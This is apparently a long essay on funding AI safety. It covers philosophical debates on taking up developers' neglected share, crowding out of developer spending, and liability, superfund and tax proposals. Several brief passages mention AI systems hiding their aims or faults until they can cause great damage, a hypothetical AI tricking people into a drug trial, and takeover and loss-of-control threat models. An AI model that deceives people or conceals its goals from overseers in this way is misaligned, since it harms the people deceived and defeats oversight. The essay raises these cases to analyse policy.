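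Some people in the field argue that donors should also give soon. Large fortunes from AI companies will take time to reach charities, so a dollar given before then may do more good than one given later. For instance, a small donor can pay for an organisation's first year and leave larger foundations to expand it. This reverses Singer's point about timing, because donors who expect others to give later should fund whatever can't wait.

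They also argue that some money is worth more because of who gives it. An organisation that inspects AI developers loses credibility if the developers pay its salaries, so it may need donors with no connection to the industry. This reason is practical, since the inspectors would need independent donors even if every developer paid its full share.

### Free to keep the money, but not to waste it

A donor who accepts Murphy's limit might reply that nobody has to do as much good as possible. But it doesn't follow that donors may give their money to anything they like.

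In *Whether and Where to Give*, Pummer imagines one stranger stuck on a railway track and a hundred strangers stuck on another, with a train heading down each track. A bystander can stop either train, but only by sacrificing an arm. The bystander may do nothing, because nobody has to give up an arm. But it seems wrong to sacrifice the arm to save the one stranger when the same sacrifice would save the hundred. Pummer concludes that, other things being equal, it is wrong to do something much worse than another option if the better option requires no greater sacrifice. So even when people may choose not to give, it can be wrong for them to give where their money does much less good.

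Pummer uses a well-known example in which a donor can spend $40,000 on either training one guide dog for a blind person in the United States or operations that restore the sight of 2,000 people in Africa who have trachoma, an eye infection. According to Pummer, a donor who cares equally about both groups is allowed to keep the money but not to spend it on the dog.

In *Effective altruism for everyone*, Horton and Pummer (2017) defend a general version of this, "Costless Good", according to which it is wrong to bear a cost for the sake of some good when the same cost would bring about a greater good. (This is Joe Horton, not the Horton who defended a softer fair-share view in 2011.) They admit that the principle is controversial and offer "Costless Aid" as a less controversial alternative.

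In AI safety, the principle limits what donors can do after they have paid their fair share. A rich person who has given $50 million may be free to stop. But if she decides to give another $10 million, she shouldn't choose a project that does a tenth as much good as another she likes equally well.

The principle puts more pressure on foundations than on individuals. The bystander may refuse to act because he would lose an arm. A foundation makes no such sacrifice, so it has little basis for claiming the freedom not to give. But the principle can also count against taking up the developers' slack, as it does in the first row of the table, at least if funding malaria work is *much* better and the foundation has no special reason to prefer AI.

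### The all-or-nothing problem

Joe Horton noticed that this kind of view seems to give terrible advice. *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing* (Pummer 2019) describes his puzzle. Two children are about to die, and an adult can save one or both, but would lose both arms either way. The adult may refuse, because the sacrifice is so great. Saving only one is wrong, because saving both requires no greater sacrifice. But then an adult who isn't going to save both seems to have a duty to let both die.

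Horton argues that an adult who is willing to lose both arms to save one child can no longer use the loss as an excuse, and so ought to save both children. If the adult won't do that, the next best thing is to save one. Pummer objects that this view implies nobody who makes a sacrifice for others ever goes beyond their duty, since anyone who makes one was willing to. It can also require less of a person who was never willing to help than of a generous one who hesitated and then kept their arms.

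Pummer prefers to deny that if doing nothing is permissible and saving one is wrong, a person should do nothing rather than save one. In his example, pressing one button saves a hundred children, and pressing another saves the same hundred and also prevents another child from losing a foot. Whoever presses either button will die horribly. Nobody has to press either button, but it would be wrong to press the first instead of the second, since a child would lose a foot for nothing. Yet it would be absurd to tell someone who refuses to press the second button that they mustn't press the first. Pummer says that such a person has a *conditional permission* to do the next best thing, given that they won't do the best.

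This is useful for anyone advising a donor who insists on funding a mediocre safety project. The adviser can say that the money would be better spent on another project without saying that the donor should keep the money. Some donors might still take the criticism badly and give nothing. Pummer suspects that even if many did, the result would be worth it as long as a few switched to much better charities, because the best charities do so much more good per dollar.

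Sinclair (2018), in *Are we conditionally obligated to be effective altruists?*, objects to the whole approach, which he calls "half-hearted non-consequentialism". It starts from a presumption that people should do the most good, and makes an exception when that would require a large sacrifice. He argues that a thoroughgoing non-consequentialist would reject that presumption. If he is right, donors can choose a cause without first showing that giving elsewhere would require a sacrifice.

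Rejecting the presumption makes it harder to explain what is wrong with saving one stranger instead of a hundred. But Sinclair's view may be easier to accept when causes are hard to compare, like AI safety and malaria. Pummer also allows that there may be no single best charity, only a top group that are roughly equal or that nobody can rank. Donors may choose freely within that group, so a donor who resents the developers could reasonably choose on that basis.

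### Ties to a cause

Donors often have personal reasons for preferring one cause. Pummer counts setting these reasons aside as a cost, since he includes losses to people's projects, concerns and relationships as well as to their comfort. Someone devoted to fighting blindness may give $1,000 to a blindness charity even if another charity would do slightly more good with it.

The philosopher Jeff McMahan discusses a rich woman who was fonder of dogs than of people. He suggests that if she had no duty to give her fortune away, she seems to have had no duty to use it to help people, because helping people instead of dogs would have been a greater sacrifice for her. Pummer disagrees when the extra sacrifice is small. He changes the railway example so that the bystander would lose an arm and get a mild sore throat by saving the hundred, but would lose only the arm by saving the one. It still seems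 wrong to save the one. Pummer might make an exception for people who are very badly off or who have already made very large sacrifices to do good.

A strong tie can therefore justify giving to a somewhat less effective cause, but a mild preference can't justify giving to a far worse one. Donors can also split their money. A woman whose brother died of leukaemia might give half her donations to leukaemia research and the other half wherever it does the most good. Her tie to leukaemia gives her no reason to spend that second half on a weak AI project.

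### Does helping the wrongdoer count as a cost?

A donor may resent that a rich company has left others to pay for reducing the dangers it creates. If damage to a person's concerns counts as a cost, so does this resentment. The resentment also has some moral basis. Finley argues that people who leave their share to others wrong those who do it for them, though he thinks the others must still do it.

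But this drawback seems too small to justify leaving people in danger. A driver hits a cyclist and speeds away, and a passer-by finds the cyclist bleeding. If the passer-by calls an ambulance and the cyclist lives, the driver may escape a manslaughter charge. The passer-by is right to find this infuriating, but still has to call the ambulance.

The objection is stronger when the alternatives are close in value. In the table's second row, the first safety dollar beyond $4 billion does 25% more good than a dollar given to fight malaria. An individual who would feel exploited by every dollar they gave to AI safety could reasonably choose malaria. If the safety dollar did two or ten times as much good, the feeling would be more like the sore throat. Trustees of a foundation have a weaker excuse, because the money isn't theirs and the people they could protect haven't exploited anyone.

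### Are wrongs worse than misfortunes?

The philosopher Daniel Butt thinks that a harm is worse when it results from wrongdoing, so losing a home to an arsonist is worse than losing it to lightning. If he is right, a donor could have a reason to prefer victims of wrongdoing, and blame would matter. Kugelberg and Stemplowska reply that even if the arson is worse, it doesn't obviously follow that bystanders have different duties.

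Duus-Otterström and Page (2023), in *Defeating Wrongdoing*, examine four reasons for putting victims of injustice first. They reject three: that these victims suffer more, that helping them first would prevent future injustice, and that doing so is good for the perpetrators. They accept the fourth, that it is better in itself to help these victims first because doing so serves *corrective justice*, the righting of wrongs. This reason is stronger for some people than for others, depending on their relation to the wrong, and a larger harm elsewhere can outweigh it.

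If this argument applies to AI, it supports giving more, since it makes the victims of careless companies a higher priority. It probably gives someone who became rich at an AI developer a stronger reason to donate than it gives a foundation whose money came from retail. But it fits present victims better than future ones. When someone uses an AI system to make intimate images of a woman without her consent, there is a wrong to correct, but a catastrophe that hasn't happened has no victims yet.

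Blame is likely to have only a small effect on a donor's choice. If a donor counts the life of a wrongdoer's victim as worth 10% more than the life of a person who would die by accident, this changes the decision only when the two charities are within about 10% of each other in lives saved per dollar. Many malaria deaths also involve wrongdoing, such as officials stealing from health budgets, so it is hard to say which cause should get the extra weight.

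### What blame can predict

Even donors who ignore blame need to know a lot about the companies at fault, because companies, unlike trees, react to what others do. In the pond example, an adult who has left might come back if the tenth adult shouts, or stay away because the tenth seems to be managing.

Suppose two developers both skip a safety test, one because its chief executive thinks the danger is exaggerated and the other because it can't find enough qualified testers. The first company is more to blame, but the donor needs to know whether each would act on the results if someone else paid for the test. The second probably would, so the donor should probably pay for its test first. If the first company would ignore the results, the donor might spend the money on public defences instead. But if bad publicity would force the first company to fix what the test finds, and its models are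 more dangerous, its test could be the better one to fund. The donor can use the company's past conduct to judge which is more likely, without deciding how much blame it deserves.

The same goes for refusing to give. Singer says that people who won't support private charities because governments ought to pay for famine relief are letting people suffer for no benefit they can point to, unless their refusal has a definite chance of bringing in government money. Likewise, a donor who withholds money from AI safety so that developers will pay needs evidence that this has a definite chance of working. If a company would cut its own safety budget by 40 cents for every dollar donated, the next dollar would be worth 1.5 times what it would be at full funding, instead of 2.5 times.

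## Does donors' money let developers pay less?

The 40 cents is an invented figure, but the worry behind it may be the strongest practical objection to paying for what developers neglect. If a foundation sets out to close the $6 billion gap, developers could respond by spending less, so that part of the foundation's money would only replace theirs.

### A temptation to leave it to others

L. Jonathan Cohen worries that someone inclined to help will be tempted not to if he knows that others accept a duty to take up the slack. In a passage that Finley quotes, Cohen reasons that such a person could infer that "those with tenderer consciences than himself would make good the deficiency", so the hungry would get the same help even if he kept his money. If many people think like this, too few remain to make up the difference. Chahboun adds that the temptation encourages people to decide hastily,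 with worse information than they would otherwise have.

Michael Ridge rejects Cohen's claim about incentives. One possible reply to Cohen follows from Ridge's view that fairness requires rescuers and the people they rescue to share the burden that defaulters leave. Carrie Jenkins's *Demands of Fairness* (2005) illustrates this view with three friends who promise to pay someone £9 for a service, £3 each. One friend then refuses to pay. Ridge thinks fairness requires the other two friends and the person they owe to lose £1 each, so the two friends should pay £4 each and the person they owe should get £8.

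If everyone followed this rule, Cohen's tempted helper could no longer assume that the outcome would be the same without him. In the AI example, governments and donors would each add $2 billion towards the $6 billion that developers failed to provide, leaving $2 billion of the work undone. A chief executive who cares about safety but hopes others will pay for it would know that a third of the gap would remain. The rule wouldn't move an executive who doesn't care, because refusing saves money whatever others do, as it saves the friend £3. But other people's generosity doesn't tempt that executive either, because they never meant to pay.

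The rule works badly when the job can't be done in part. Two-thirds of a safety test, for example, may be useless. Ridge also discussed diners who leave a tip together, one of whom refuses to contribute even though the waiter depends on tips. A reader replied to Jenkins that if he were dining with one such friend, he would pay either his own share or the whole tip, but would never split the difference.

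Donors can also weaken the temptation to pay less without leaving work undone, because the temptation depends on what a company expects. A company can't plan around a foundation's unannounced payment for one neglected test, but every developer can plan around a promise to pay for any test that developers skip. Cohen's objection to open-ended commitments fits this difference. However, a foundation that makes unannounced payments for the same company's neglected tests every year has more or less made a commitment.

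### How much a gift adds

In economics, one party's spending *crowds out* another's when it causes the other to spend less. If developers cut their safety budgets by c dollars for every dollar that donors give, a gift of G dollars adds (1 − c) × G to total safety spending. At c = 0.4, a gift of $1 billion adds $0.6 billion, so each additional dollar of safety work costs donors 1/0.6, or about $1.67.

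Let v be the good that an additional dollar of safety work does, counting the good done by a dollar spent on fighting malaria as 1. The gift beats malaria work if

(1 − c) × v > 1

At c = 0.4, safety work has to be at least 1.67 times as good as malaria work. The last column below uses v = 2.5, the value for a donor who would find the two causes equally good if everyone paid for safety in full.

| Crowding-out rate c | Work added by a $1 billion gift | Donors' cost per added dollar | Value of a donated dollar if v = 2.5 |
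|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | $1.5 billion | $0.67 | 3.75 |
| 0 | $1 billion | $1.00 | 2.5 |
| 0.4 | $0.6 billion | $1.67 | 1.5 |
| 0.6 | $0.4 billion | $2.50 | 1 |
| 0.75 | $0.25 billion | $4.00 | 0.63 |
| 1 | nothing | – | 0 |

When the rate c is negative, developers spend more because donors do, which is called *crowding in*. When c is 1, developers cut their own spending by a dollar for every dollar donors give.

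The same arithmetic applies to donors who withhold money to make developers pay. At c = 0.4, if donors hold back $1 billion, developers add $0.4 billion and the other $0.6 billion of work doesn't happen. Holding back makes sense only if c is high or the money would do more good elsewhere. Also, a company that dissolved a safety team because outsiders were doing its work may not hire a new one when the outsiders run out of money.

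The formula also assumes that donors fund the same kind of work that companies cut. If the donors' project does w of good per dollar and the work the company cuts did m, a donated dollar is worth w − c × m. For example, if c = 0.4 and a donor funds research worth 2 per dollar, each donated dollar is worth 1.8 when the company drops routine checks worth 0.5 per dollar, compared with 1.2 when it drops equally good research. A company will presumably cut the work it values least, which may not be the work the public needs least.

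### What studies of charities have found

Most of the evidence on crowding out concerns charities that receive government grants. The economist James Andreoni reviews it in *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?*, published by the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organisation. In the simplest theory, crowding out is complete. People who care only about their own spending and a shelter's total budget will give the shelter $100 less if the government taxes them $100 to support it. But people also enjoy giving and like to look generous, so they may cut their gifts by less.

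Measuring how much donors' money displaces developers' own spending is difficult because the same event can raise both. After an earthquake, governments and private donors both send more to the Red Cross, which makes it look as if one's giving encourages the other's. Similarly, donors and developers may both have spent more on AI safety after the Hugging Face break-in, even if each gift displaced some company money.

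Abigail Payne was among the first to correct for this. She and Andreoni later studied American and Canadian charities, and Sarah Smith joined them for a study of British ones.

| Study | Evidence | What happened to other income |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, 1998 | American nonprofits | Private gifts fell by about 50 cents per dollar of grant |
| Andreoni and Payne | More than 8,000 American charities | Fell by about 75 cents |
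| Andreoni and Payne | More than 13,000 Canadian charities over 15 years | Fell by close to a dollar |
| Andreoni, Payne and Smith | More than 5,000 applications for British lottery grants, 2002–2005 | Did not fall by the full grant, and may have risen |

The British study has the most convincing design. A panel of citizens scored every application for a large lottery grant, then met in public to choose the winners. When two charities had similar scores, the panel sometimes funded the lower-scoring one. Andreoni, Payne and Smith compared how the incomes of funded and rejected charities changed afterwards. The grants raised total income for years, and the signs of crowding in were strongest among charities with incomes under £1 million a year.

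The North American studies show why private gifts fell. In the United States, about 53 of the 75 cents lost came from charities doing less fundraising once they had a grant. Many charities set a yearly target and stop asking when they reach it, even if another dollar spent on fundraising would bring in more than a dollar. In Canada, the whole fall in individual giving came from events such as gala dinners. People who gave directly gave more after a grant, perhaps because they took it as a sign of quality.

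Asking greatly affects how much people give. In an experiment at an American supermarket, Salvation Army bell ringers who said "Please give today" nearly doubled donations when they covered both main doors. When they covered only one, 30% more people went through the other door.

Other reviews reach less settled conclusions. *Government support and charitable donations* (2017), which pools earlier studies, found that donations fell as government support rose (crowding out) in about two-thirds of estimates and rose with it (crowding in) in the rest. In experiments, an extra dollar of government support was associated with 64 cents less in donations, while in other kinds of data it was associated with 6 cents more. Participants in experiments may react more strongly because they can see exactly what the government has paid, which real donors seldom know. IZA World of Labor's *Does government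 spending crowd out voluntary labor and donations?* concludes that there is little evidence of crowding out. *Crowding-out or crowding-in*, by de Wit, Bekkers and Wiepking, compares four theories and finds that none explains the variation in results well enough.

These studies measure how private donors react to a government's money, so they don't show a foundation how an AI developer will react to donors' money. A developer gets no warm glow from its safety budget, though it may get good publicity. Its shareholders may also want it to save money wherever it can.

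The mechanism behind the American results may apply to AI developers better than the numbers do. A developer's safety team also has to ask for its budget, and for computing power that other teams want. If a nonprofit publishes a free set of tests, the team may ask for less, or its managers may see no reason to pay for the same thing twice. Spending might then fall because the team asked for less, as the charities did, without anyone deciding to exploit donors.

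No one seems to have measured c for AI safety, so there is no good evidence yet that gifts to the field are mostly wasted. Hohl and Roser made a similar point about carbon leakage. A large grantmaker could try to measure c by copying the lottery study. It would score its applicants, note which topics narrowly won or missed funding, and check two years later whether developers were doing less work on the funded topics. The main obstacle is that developers publish little about what they work on.

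### A thermostat for safety spending

Some people in the field have argued this year that donors should expect heavy crowding out, at least for some kinds of work. They reason that safety work protects a company's reputation and helps it avoid lawsuits and new regulation, so a company that cares only about profit will spend on it until another dollar on safety earns no more than another dollar on making its models more capable.

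Suppose $2 billion of safety work is commercially worthwhile for a developer. If donors pay for $0.5 billion of it, the developer needs to pay for only $1.5 billion, and the total stays at $2 billion. Donors raise the total only after they have replaced the company's whole budget. If they gave $2.5 billion, the total would rise by $0.5 billion, so each added dollar would cost them $5. The logic is the same as in the simple theory of charity, except that the company cares about profit where the taxpayer cares about the shelter.

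When AI systems visibly misbehave, people worry, and companies and regulators do more about safety. As misbehaviour becomes rarer, people worry less and the effort falls again. A gift that prevents small, visible failures may therefore mostly replace safety work that those failures would have prompted, just as a wood stove lit in the room with the thermostat mostly replaces heat from the boiler.

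On this account, developers now aim for a higher level of safety. The Hugging Face break-in gave companies stronger commercial reasons to invest in safety and security, and more such incidents could push governments to act. OpenAI's new monitoring and its pause in some training fit this account, but they are one company's response to one incident, and they came only after the damage.

Total safety spending could be too low even if developers spend less when donors spend more. Companies and governments respond to the danger they can see, and they wouldn't see the danger from an AI system that hid its aims. Donors could still help by funding work that raises the level of safety others aim for, such as campaigning for regulation, or work that companies and governments don't take into account when deciding how much to do themselves, such as research that will matter only for much more capable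 systems.

Some supporters go further and suggest that preventing small failures could be harmful. They reason that failures are survivable until AI systems can take over the world, and may lead to a treaty. It might then be better if companies held back some methods for controlling AI systems until they were needed to prevent a takeover, and accepted more incidents in the meantime.

Planning for this is dangerous, because it would work only if people knew roughly when failures will stop being survivable, and nobody does. Incidents also have victims, such as Hugging Face. A town might install a traffic light only after a serious crash, but that wouldn't excuse leaving a broken brake unrepaired. A government frightened by an incident may also pass a bad law or fail to pass one.

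The milder version of the argument is more useful, but it also has limits. Its supporters accept that effort adjusts late and unevenly, so a company can spend too little for a year before an incident prompts it to spend more. Work that donors pay for during that year isn't wasted, even if the company would have paid for it later. The argument also leaves out motives other than profit, which some developers clearly have. It applies only to work that removes warning signs, and much safety work produces them. For example, a published test showing that a model will help with a cyberattack gives companies and regulators a reason to do more before anyone is attacked.

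### Which work would companies do anyway?

Crowding out should therefore depend on the kind of work a donor funds. The rates in the table are guesses, chosen to show how much the differences could matter. The last column shows how valuable a dollar of work must be for a donation to do as much good as an equal donation to a malaria charity.

| Kind of work | Would a developer pay for it? | Guess at c | Break-even value |
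|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment work that improves products | Usually, because customers want the result | 0.8 | 5 |
| Independent testing | For its own tests, but less often for outsiders' | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| Basic research | Seldom, if the benefit is distant or goes to rivals | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Policy work | Hardly ever, if it would restrict the company | 0 | 1 |

Training a model not to delete a customer's files is alignment work, but a company must also do it to sell the model. A donation for this sort of work may only speed up what the developer would have done anyway. Getting a method four months sooner could be worth a lot just before the release of a dangerous model, but very little otherwise.

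Developers test their own models, so a donor who pays for more of the same tests may replace some of their work. Developers are less likely to pay for a tester who can publish embarrassing results, and the freedom to publish them is much of what makes independent testing useful. Donations would replace more of developers' spending if a law required developers to pay for outside tests, because donors would then be funding tests that developers already had to pay for.

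Basic research is close to a public good, so companies are likely to underpay for it. Research on treaties, such as ways to check that countries are keeping an agreement to limit AI training, is an even clearer case, since no developer could sell the result. But once a line of research starts to improve products, companies will pay for it, and donors should consider moving on.

When donors fund policy work, the main risk is that companies spend against them, for example by lobbying harder. This also reduces what a gift achieves, but it isn't crowding out.

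The AI Risk Mitigation (ARM) Fund's *The case for independent AI safety funding* gives reasons to expect low replacement rates for work outside companies. It argues that developers prefer safety measures that also help their finances, and may play down serious risks to promote their products. Outside researchers may also find it easier to disagree with the companies in public. The appeal dates from soon after AI companies started their $10 million safety fund in 2023, which concentrated on finding dangerous abilities and weaknesses in models. ARM Fund thought the industry was neglecting alignment theory, work on making models robust to attack, and research into the inner workings of small models. It also pointed out that companies hire established researchers but do little to train newcomers.

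ARM Fund was asking for money when it made these points, and companies may have changed their priorities since. Its point about criticism is likely to last, because a company has little reason to pay people to accuse it of recklessness. Its point about training is less clear. Some of its grantees went on to work with or for the large developers, where they could put their ideas into practice. But when donors pay to train someone a developer then hires, they also save the developer the cost of training.

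ARM Fund also mentions new methods that nonprofits and universities developed and companies later adopted. This is the best reason to think that c could be negative. A company may be unwilling to spend $20 million on an untried method but willing to spend it once a nonprofit has used a $2 million gift to show that the method works. The gift would then have drawn in ten times its value in company money.

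Early gifts can also draw in money for projects with large fixed costs, which no one wants to fund unless others will. Charity fundraisers therefore often collect about 30% of the target from a few large donors before they announce a campaign. Five developers might each be willing to pay $14 million towards a shared testing centre that costs $100 million, but only if it is sure to open. Together they would pay $70 million, which is not enough to build it. If donors commit the first $30 million, the centre gets built, and each donated dollar produces $3.33 of work. The British lottery grants are consistent with this, since applicants usually wanted money for a distinct new activity. Donors probably have a better chance of drawing in company money if they pay for something new than if they cover running costs.

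### Are donors subsidising AI companies?

Crowding out also leaves developers with money they would otherwise have spent on safety. If a developer uses that money to build more powerful models, the donor has helped pay for the danger as well as the protection.

This changes the formula. If u is the good done by each dollar the company saves, which is negative if the dollar speeds up a reckless race, then a donated dollar is worth (1 − c) × v + c × u. With v = 2 and c = 0.4, it is worth 1.2 if the savings do neither good nor harm. If each saved dollar does half as much harm as a dollar to the malaria charity does good, the donated dollar is worth 1, the same as one given to that charity. If c is 0.1, as it might be for basic research, the same harm matters much less, and the donated dollar is still worth 1.75.

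The money developers save is probably too little to speed them up much. Suppose donors spend $100 million on alignment work that Anthropic would otherwise have done, and Anthropic saves $80 million. At its rate of spending in the first half of 2026, that would pay for less than two days of its compute and infrastructure. If donors publish the work and five developers each save as much, the industry saves $400 million, four times what the donors gave. But publication also lets all five use the work, which may be why the donors paid for it.

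Donor-funded safety research could help developers much more through useful discoveries than through the money it saves them. For example, training models on people's judgments helped turn chatbots into products that hundreds of millions of people use. A donor who worries about the pace of AI should therefore focus more on whether a method will make models more capable than on whether it saves developers money.

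Donors also disagree about whether u is negative for every company. Those who think a particular developer is more careful than its rivals, as some think of Anthropic, may see more money for that developer as a benefit, while those who think all developers are racing will see it as a harm. This judgement alone can change a donor's decision, at least when c is high.

Doing a rich company's work for nothing is galling for a charity, but that alone is a poor reason to leave people in danger. A charity that fits free smoke alarms in rented flats should stop only if its work keeps landlords from fitting their own, as it might if a housing inspector were coming next week to check for alarms.

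Some donors have a more direct financial tie to developers. Dustin Moskovitz, whose money funds Good Ventures, and Jaan Tallinn, another large donor to AI safety, both invested in Anthropic's first major funding round. Such investors can argue that the founders could easily have raised the money elsewhere. If so, the high rate of crowding out counts in the donors' favour, because their investment would have replaced ordinary investors' money almost dollar for dollar and hardly sped the company up, while the profits can now pay for safety work.

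But an ordinary investor couldn't have replaced everything these donors gave Anthropic. When someone known for worrying about AI invests in a developer, talented engineers may take it as a sign that the company is safe to join. The investor may also find it harder to criticise the company later.

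## Can donors make developers pay instead?

A donor can try to make developers spend more on safety instead of replacing their money. Simon Caney calls this kind of response to default changing incentives. It has a particular advantage in AI because most of the safety work that developers neglect in the invented example needs their participation. A foundation can't buy that participation, but it can pay for lawyers, draft legislation and campaigns that push developers to do the work themselves.

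Reformers have proposed liability for harm, shared liability across the industry, a fund modelled on climate law, and taxes.

### Treating AI like dynamite

Under current American law, a person harmed by an AI system usually has to prove that the developer was negligent. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* explains that courts define negligence narrowly. If a driver hits someone, the court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether it was reasonable to drive such a large car. Similarly, a court would ask whether a developer ran the usual tests, but not whether it should have released the model at all. If a criminal gets round the model's safeguards and uses it for a huge scam, the victims would probably lose a lawsuit against the developer, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards were weak.

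Gabriel Weil, a law professor, wants courts to apply *strict liability* to AI developers, which would make them pay for the harm they cause however careful they were. Strict liability already covers abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. Developers would pay victims after the harm occurred, but the prospect of paying would give them a reason to take more precautions. Weil expects customers to bear part of the cost through higher prices.

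Developers underinvest in safety partly because a disaster could cost more than the company is worth, and strict liability does little about that. Weil proposes adding punitive damages when a smaller accident was a near miss for a much larger one. He imagines an AI system that can't find enough volunteers for a drug trial and tricks people into joining, some of whom suffer terrible side effects. The company would pay for their injuries, and also for the risk that a system with the same faults but more patience would have done far more damage.

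Whether this works depends on how common near misses are. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $5 trillion. If there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, courts would have to add $5 billion to the damages in each near-miss case to make developers face the full expected cost. A large developer could pay that. If there are only ten near misses per catastrophe, courts would have to add $500 billion to each, more than the $400 billion that Baker thinks a company like Anthropic could really lose. An AI system that hides its faults until it can do great damage would produce few near misses. Weil accepts that if near misses are rare, governments may have to require approval before models are released.

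He also accepts that liability won't make companies pay for enough safety research, since the research is a public good, and suggests funding it through prizes, subsidies and philanthropy. Strict liability would therefore work best on precautions that donors can't buy, and donors would still have to fund much of the research they already support.

### Making developers cover each other

In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) proposes that if a developer caused a disaster and couldn't pay for all the damage, the other developers would have to pay the rest. American insurers already do something similar for the customers of an insurer that fails. Each company's share would depend on how risky it was, which regulators could estimate from its computing power, the size of its models and its AI revenue.

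Suppose a developer causes $1 trillion of damage and can pay $400 billion, leaving four other companies to pay the remaining $600 billion. If one of the four is three times as risky as each of the others, it would pay $300 billion and the others $100 billion each. But if the damage were $5 trillion and each of the five companies could pay at most $400 billion, victims would still bear $3 trillion. Friedman notes that Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion.

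This would give other developers, rather than donors, a legal duty to take up the slack. A careful company would pay for a careless one's disaster, which looks like the burden dumping that Finley condemns. Friedman sees a benefit, because each company would have a reason to watch its rivals, share safety methods with them and agree to outside audits.

A company might also take more risks if it knew that its rivals would cover part of the damage. Friedman's main safeguard is to make the company use up its own money before its rivals pay. He would allow exceptions, because a bankrupt developer's technology could end up with a more reckless owner. A deeper problem is that the rivals owe nothing until a court finds the company liable, so sharing the liability changes very little if courts rarely do.

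### A superfund for AI

In 2024, Vermont passed a law that charges fossil fuel companies for the damage climate change does to the state. It applies to companies responsible for more than a billion tonnes of greenhouse gases over about two decades, and each pays in proportion to its emissions. *Building an AI Superfund* (Frazier, 2024) suggests a similar law for AI. If AI led to more cyberattacks, developers would repay part of what the state spent on recovering from them. Large employers that replaced workers quickly would help pay for retraining.

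The state would send one bill on everyone's behalf, so individual victims wouldn't have to sue. Frazier thinks dividing the bill could be easier than it sounds, because a handful of companies make the most advanced models. But he admits it's a big assumption that attacks can be traced to AI. Vermont needed consultants to work out who owed what. Frazier also expected a long legal fight over whether a state can charge companies for conduct that was lawful at the time. The federal government sued in 2025 to block Vermont's law and a similar one in New York.

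An AI superfund might avoid part of that fight if it covered only conduct after the law passed. It would still only reimburse the state for money already spent, so it would give developers a reason to be careful but would not fund safety tests in advance.

### Taxes, and where the money goes

A tax can raise money before anything goes wrong. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists taxes on data centres, chips, data, AI companies' revenue and automation. Depending on the tax, data centre operators, chip importers, AI companies, business users or employers would pay.

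Faivre and Cen (2026) argue in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that taxes can discourage harm, share out the gains from AI and pay for government oversight. They also point to a practical advantage in the United States, where Congress can pass major tax laws with a simple majority. Most other laws need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster.

A tax on AI companies fills the safety gap only if the government spends the revenue on safety, and the best-known proposals have other purposes. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would take half the stock of the biggest AI companies and put it in a public wealth fund, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (2026). Another bill would tax tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, and spend the money on housing, infrastructure, child care and elder care, according to Osmonbekov's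 *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (2026).

The effects of a tax also depend on what the government taxes. A token tax falls mostly on customer use, so a company could respond by moving chips from serving customers to training stronger models. A tax on electricity or chips makes safety research more expensive along with other computing. Taxing only the computing power used to make models more capable would avoid both problems, but inspectors would need to know what each company's chips were doing, as in Dean and Larsen's proposal to log every job. Faivre and Cen also warn that companies may move their computing to places with lower taxes.

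| Instrument | Who gets the bill | When | Main weakness | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | The developer that caused the harm | After the harm | Disasters larger than the company | Proposal |
| Shared liability | Other developers | After a disaster that one company can't pay for | Useless if courts rarely find anyone liable | Proposal |
| AI superfund | Developers and perhaps large employers | After the state has spent money | Tracing harm to AI | Proposal, though Vermont has a climate version |
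| AI taxes | Depends on the tax | Before or after harm | Revenue may go elsewhere | Virginia has approved one on data centres' electricity use, and several federal bills are pending |

The main American laws on advanced AI are about disclosure. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety plans and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Dougherty's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that the Illinois law covers models that took massive computing power to train and earn more than $500 million a year. These laws give outsiders information that could help in a lawsuit, but they don't make developers pay for harm regardless of fault or fund anyone else's safety work.

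Congress has not moved beyond proposals. Senators from both parties want makers and users of advanced AI to face civil and criminal liability for its misuse, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. A House Democrat has drafted a bill to make it easier to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Older laws already cover some harms. In October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection law, claiming that ChatGPT harms minors.

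### Customers or capabilities research?

A developer that has to pay more for safety could cover the cost by raising its prices, cutting its research or earning less for its shareholders. Gan models part of this choice by asking where extra computing power for safety research should come from. The model includes no prices, so customers in it can lose service but not money.

At the start, a developer uses 50% of its compute for capabilities research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. Its total compute doubles every six months. The company takes 18 months to get from an AI that can automate coding to one that outperforms top experts. If it goes at full speed, the chance of humanity losing control of AI is 75%. Gan takes that figure from an example by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. (The fall from 25% to 14% mentioned earlier comes from a version with a lower starting risk.)

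Suppose a regulator lets customers lose up to 11.5% of the services they would have received over the 18 months, about two months' worth. If the extra safety compute comes from customers, the safety share can rise from 5% to 14.8% while theirs falls to 35.2%. New models arrive just as early, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57.7%. It falls to 52.1% if the company puts about a quarter of its compute into safety at the beginning and returns to 5% later. Early discoveries have more time to be useful, and customers lose less when compute is diverted early because the company's models and chips are not yet doing as much for them.

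If the compute comes from capabilities research instead, each percentage point delays the end of the 18 months by about three days. Each point also reduces the danger by 25% more than a point taken from customers, because safety researchers have longer to work before each stronger model arrives. Customers are still worse off, because they have to wait longer for better models.

The better source of compute for safety depends on whether customers can use the chips freed when capabilities research ends. If they can use all of them, they lose a lot from a delay, and it is better to take the compute from their current use. If they can't use any, the best fixed division is 40.7% for capabilities research, 14.3% for safety and 45% for customers, which gives a 54.8% chance of catastrophe. The better source changes when customers' eventual share of compute is 63.5%.

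Other assumptions can also change the answer. If capabilities research starts with more than 64% of compute, the developer should cut that share, however many chips customers could use later. Anthropic's accounts suggest that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, though these include free users and some safety work. But if safety research were only a tenth as productive as Gan assumes, taking compute from customers would reduce the danger more than slowing capabilities research would.

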